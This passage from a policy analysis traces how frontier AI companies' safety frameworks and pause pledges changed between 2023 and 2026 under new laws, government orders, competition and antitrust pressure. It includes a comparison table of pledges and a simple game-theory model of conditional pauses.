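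Deadlines explain the first two frameworks less well, because no government required a framework in 2023. The British government did, however, ask developers to publish their safety policies before its summit. Anthropic (2026) says that when it wrote its policy, it hoped competitors would introduce similar ones and that these policies might later inform laws. By that account, Anthropic was trying to shape legislation, whereas pre-emption theory assumes that companies want to avoid it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed, which partly supports its account.

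Rivalry can spread safety practices as well as weaken them, because competitors copy one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says in its footnotes that two of its new internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

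### What the laws now require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

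New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a comparable law. In the European Union, duties for the most capable general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines for another year. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. The code requires those that follow it to base release decisions on whether a model's risks are acceptable, but they set much of the standard themselves.

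No frontier developer appears to have paid a public penalty under any of these laws. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The dispute was about ambiguous wording in the framework. It calls for safeguards against misalignment when a model rated High for hacking is in large-scale internal use, but the reason it gives refers to models that can also act alone for long periods. OpenAI denied the accusation and said the safeguards were necessary only for models with both abilities.

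The case shows that requiring companies to keep their own promises makes precise and ambitious promises legally risky. A company can protect itself by writing vaguely or by keeping its legal commitments in a separate document. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now have separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework for California and the EU, and described its older framework as covering practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

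Companies may have innocent reasons for keeping their voluntary framework separate from the one the law requires, because the laws define terms differently than the companies do. OpenAI's framework, for example, addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above California's threshold. But a company with two documents can weaken the voluntary one without necessarily breaking the law.

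#### The return of manipulation

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is unusually clear evidence that law affects which risks companies cover. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Fortune (2025) reported that a mandatory test for whether models could spread disinformation had become voluntary. In July 2025, the EU published its code, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always consider. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation.

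Anthropic also covers manipulation in its compliance framework but not in the list of dangers in its voluntary policy. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code appeared. Meta refused to sign the code, and its April 2026 framework covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but not manipulation. xAI fits this pattern less well, since it signed the code's safety chapter but did not make manipulation a separate category in the framework it published weeks later.

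Measured risk would not easily explain why OpenAI stopped covering manipulation and then restored it in a document written for regulators. But this evidence concerns only what the documents cover, and the companies may have done little about the risk itself. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's approaches to manipulation as exploratory.

### When the US government stepped in

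In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class technology with safeguards for public use. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Future of Life Institute reports that the department cited national security in the order, and that similar restrictions later applied to Sol, a model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. The order against Fable was temporary, and Anthropic released a newer version to the public in November.

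These interventions did not depend on any AI safety law or on what the companies had promised. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview in April and added safeguards before the June release, but officials still stopped the model. A developer could respond by explaining its safeguards more fully, so that officials trust them, or by saying less in public about what a model can do and briefing the government privately. The December statement on cryptography shows some of both approaches.

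The orders also made the threat of government action more credible than it had been in February, when Anthropic complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate". Pre-emption theory predicts stronger promises when that threat grows, and in September the leading developers promised President Trump that they would accept outside audits. But that agreement also followed Coxon's resignation and several disclosed break-ins, so the orders were at most one of its causes.

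The administration acted against models with strong hacking abilities, but Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as made up, according to Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site summarising an Associated Press report. If developers respond mainly to this government, they will probably do more about hacking than about loss of control. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's hacking abilities fit that prediction, but the model's test results could also explain them.

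### The weakening of pause pledges

As companies published fuller documents, they also promised less about when they would stop. Anthropic's 2023 wording below is as PC Gamer quoted it, and its newer wording comes from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The earlier OpenAI rule comes from the framework that OpenAI (2023) introduced as a living document.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
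|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: its policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: on its recommendations for the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| OpenAI | December 2023: to release only models that it rated medium risk or lower after safeguards | April 2025: if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
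| Google DeepMind | May 2024: to put release or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready | February 2025: following parts of the framework may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| Meta | February 2025: to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce | April 2026: a weaker pause commitment, according to the Future of Life Institute |

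#### Anthropic's conditions

In its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models. It defines these roughly as models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
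- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. One such competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. In that case, Anthropic still promises to carry out its own safety plans and publish its reasoning, but it no longer promises to wait.

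Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. But Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so the company was responding to a forecast.

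Anthropic also said that its tests had not produced the clear results that the policy relied on. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some of the strongest security measures may also be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, said that protection against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

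Anthropic could have met its old promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it said it rejected this option because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Openly withdrawing the promise was more honest, but outsiders still lost a commitment they had relied on. According to thezvi, many outsiders who follow the company closely believed that it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such commitments are worthless.

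#### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's clause is narrower. OpenAI can lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a competitor has released or developed a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The framework still says that OpenAI will halt development of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

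The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitor's model without safeguards raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 5%, and that relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would add another 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI might reasonably call that increase small. But if ten developers each added that much, together they would add one percentage point, as much as the original 1% risk.

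OpenAI's promise to remain safer than the competitor does not prevent it from weakening its own safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and the competitor's rate 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and still keep the promise, so the weakest developer would set the standard for everyone else.

#### The expert panel's criticism

The Future of Life Institute's panel made a similar argument. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute concluded that promises that lapse when competitors do less give the whole industry an incentive to lower its standards. It also noted that the frameworks rarely specify in numbers what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

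Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its panel includes prominent advocates of such action. This matters more for the grades than for the finding that the pledges weakened, because anyone can check that finding against the documents.

### What the retreat implies about each driver

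Promises to stop became weaker between 2023 and 2026, even as models became more dangerous on almost every measure. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that measured risk drives commitments. One possible reason, based on Anthropic's account, is that ambiguous tests are a poor trigger for stopping.

Safety measures took a different course. Anthropic weakened its pledge on 24 February 2026 but restricted Mythos Preview six weeks later, although its policy did not require it to. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)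 that the two developments had added urgency to its work on safeguards.

OpenAI paused alone, so a company can evidently pause despite competition, but competition may make companies unwilling to promise a pause in advance. A company that has promised to pause may have to do so when stopping would hurt its business most, whereas one that pauses by choice can decide when to resume. Counting promises would therefore show developers becoming less careful in 2026, even though some of them would look more careful if judged by the costly safety measures they took.

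Critical headlines about the change did not lead Anthropic to restore its pledge. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, still contained the appendix on competitors. Such coverage may even discourage companies from making promises, because a company that never promised to pause cannot get bad press for withdrawing the promise.

Changes in either government pressure or rivalry could explain when Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their conditions about competitors. California's governor vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The two companies added the conditions in the following three months, as pre-emption theory would predict. But also in January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that made the race look much closer. A study that examined only one of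 these changes would attribute the effects of both to it.

The content of the commitments the companies gave up is more informative than the timing. The new laws require large developers to publish frameworks and report on risks, and the companies strengthened their promises on both. They weakened their promises to stop even if competitors continue, which no American state law requires. Anthropic's new policy follows this pattern, replacing its pledge to pause with risk reports every three to six months and, for its most capable models, outside reviews.

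Conviction explains less than it seems to, because it is consistent with both making the pledge and dropping it and so can't be used to predict either decision. Anthropic's leaders could sincerely have made the pledge because they feared AI, and later dropped it because they feared what would happen if less careful companies took the lead.

### Conditional promises and the antitrust suit

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind supported slowing or pausing AI development in principle, but only if other leading developers, including Chinese ones, did the same under terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute noted that the proposals did not set out what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

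Whether a conditional promise can work depends on what each company wants. Suppose a developer assigns a value of 3 to everyone pausing, 2 to racing while the others pause, 1 to everyone racing, and 0 to pausing while any competitor races. If q is the chance that all its competitors will pause, pausing has an expected value of 3q and racing has an expected value of 2q + (1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above one half. With three competitors who are each 80% likely to pause, independently of one another, q is 0.51, so the developer pauses. A fourth such competitor lowers q to 0.41, so the developer races.

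In this situation, disclosure can help companies slow down, because credible evidence that competitors have stopped raises q. Anthropic's policy says that its commitments may help avoid a race to the bottom if developers show clearly that they prioritise safety. But if racing while others pause is worth more than 3, a developer would race no matter how much it trusted its competitors, and only an enforceable agreement or a law would stop it.

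In the United States, an agreement between competitors to slow AI development might be illegal. Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have filed a class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division, Finance.ua reports. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. They date the agreement to July 2026, when leading developers signed a joint statement that strong competitive pressure prevented them from slowing down unilaterally.

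The companies may have meant the statement as a plea for regulation, and saying that no company can slow down alone does not amount to an agreement to slow down together. American courts generally require evidence of an agreement, because competitors may act alike without conspiring. But the companies later supported Amodei's September proposal, which gives the plaintiffs more to cite.

The plaintiffs accept that safety might require a pause. They object that collective limits would replace each company's own responsibility, and that private agreements between self-interested companies are the wrong way to control safety. A good motive might not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that engineers could not justify an agreement to limit competition by arguing that competing on price would endanger the public.

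Antitrust risk gives developers a reason to prefer separate policies with conditions about competitors over a joint promise, even if a joint promise would be more effective. Amodei acknowledged the risk in his essay and hoped for a government exemption. Altman replied that OpenAI supported uniform federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption before starting work.

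A law imposing the same limits on every American developer would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not conspiring. It would not bind Chinese developers. The state newspaper China Daily described the calls for restraint as a response to growing competition from Beijing, and noted that Amodei wrote openly in his essay about slowing China's progress and widening the American lead.
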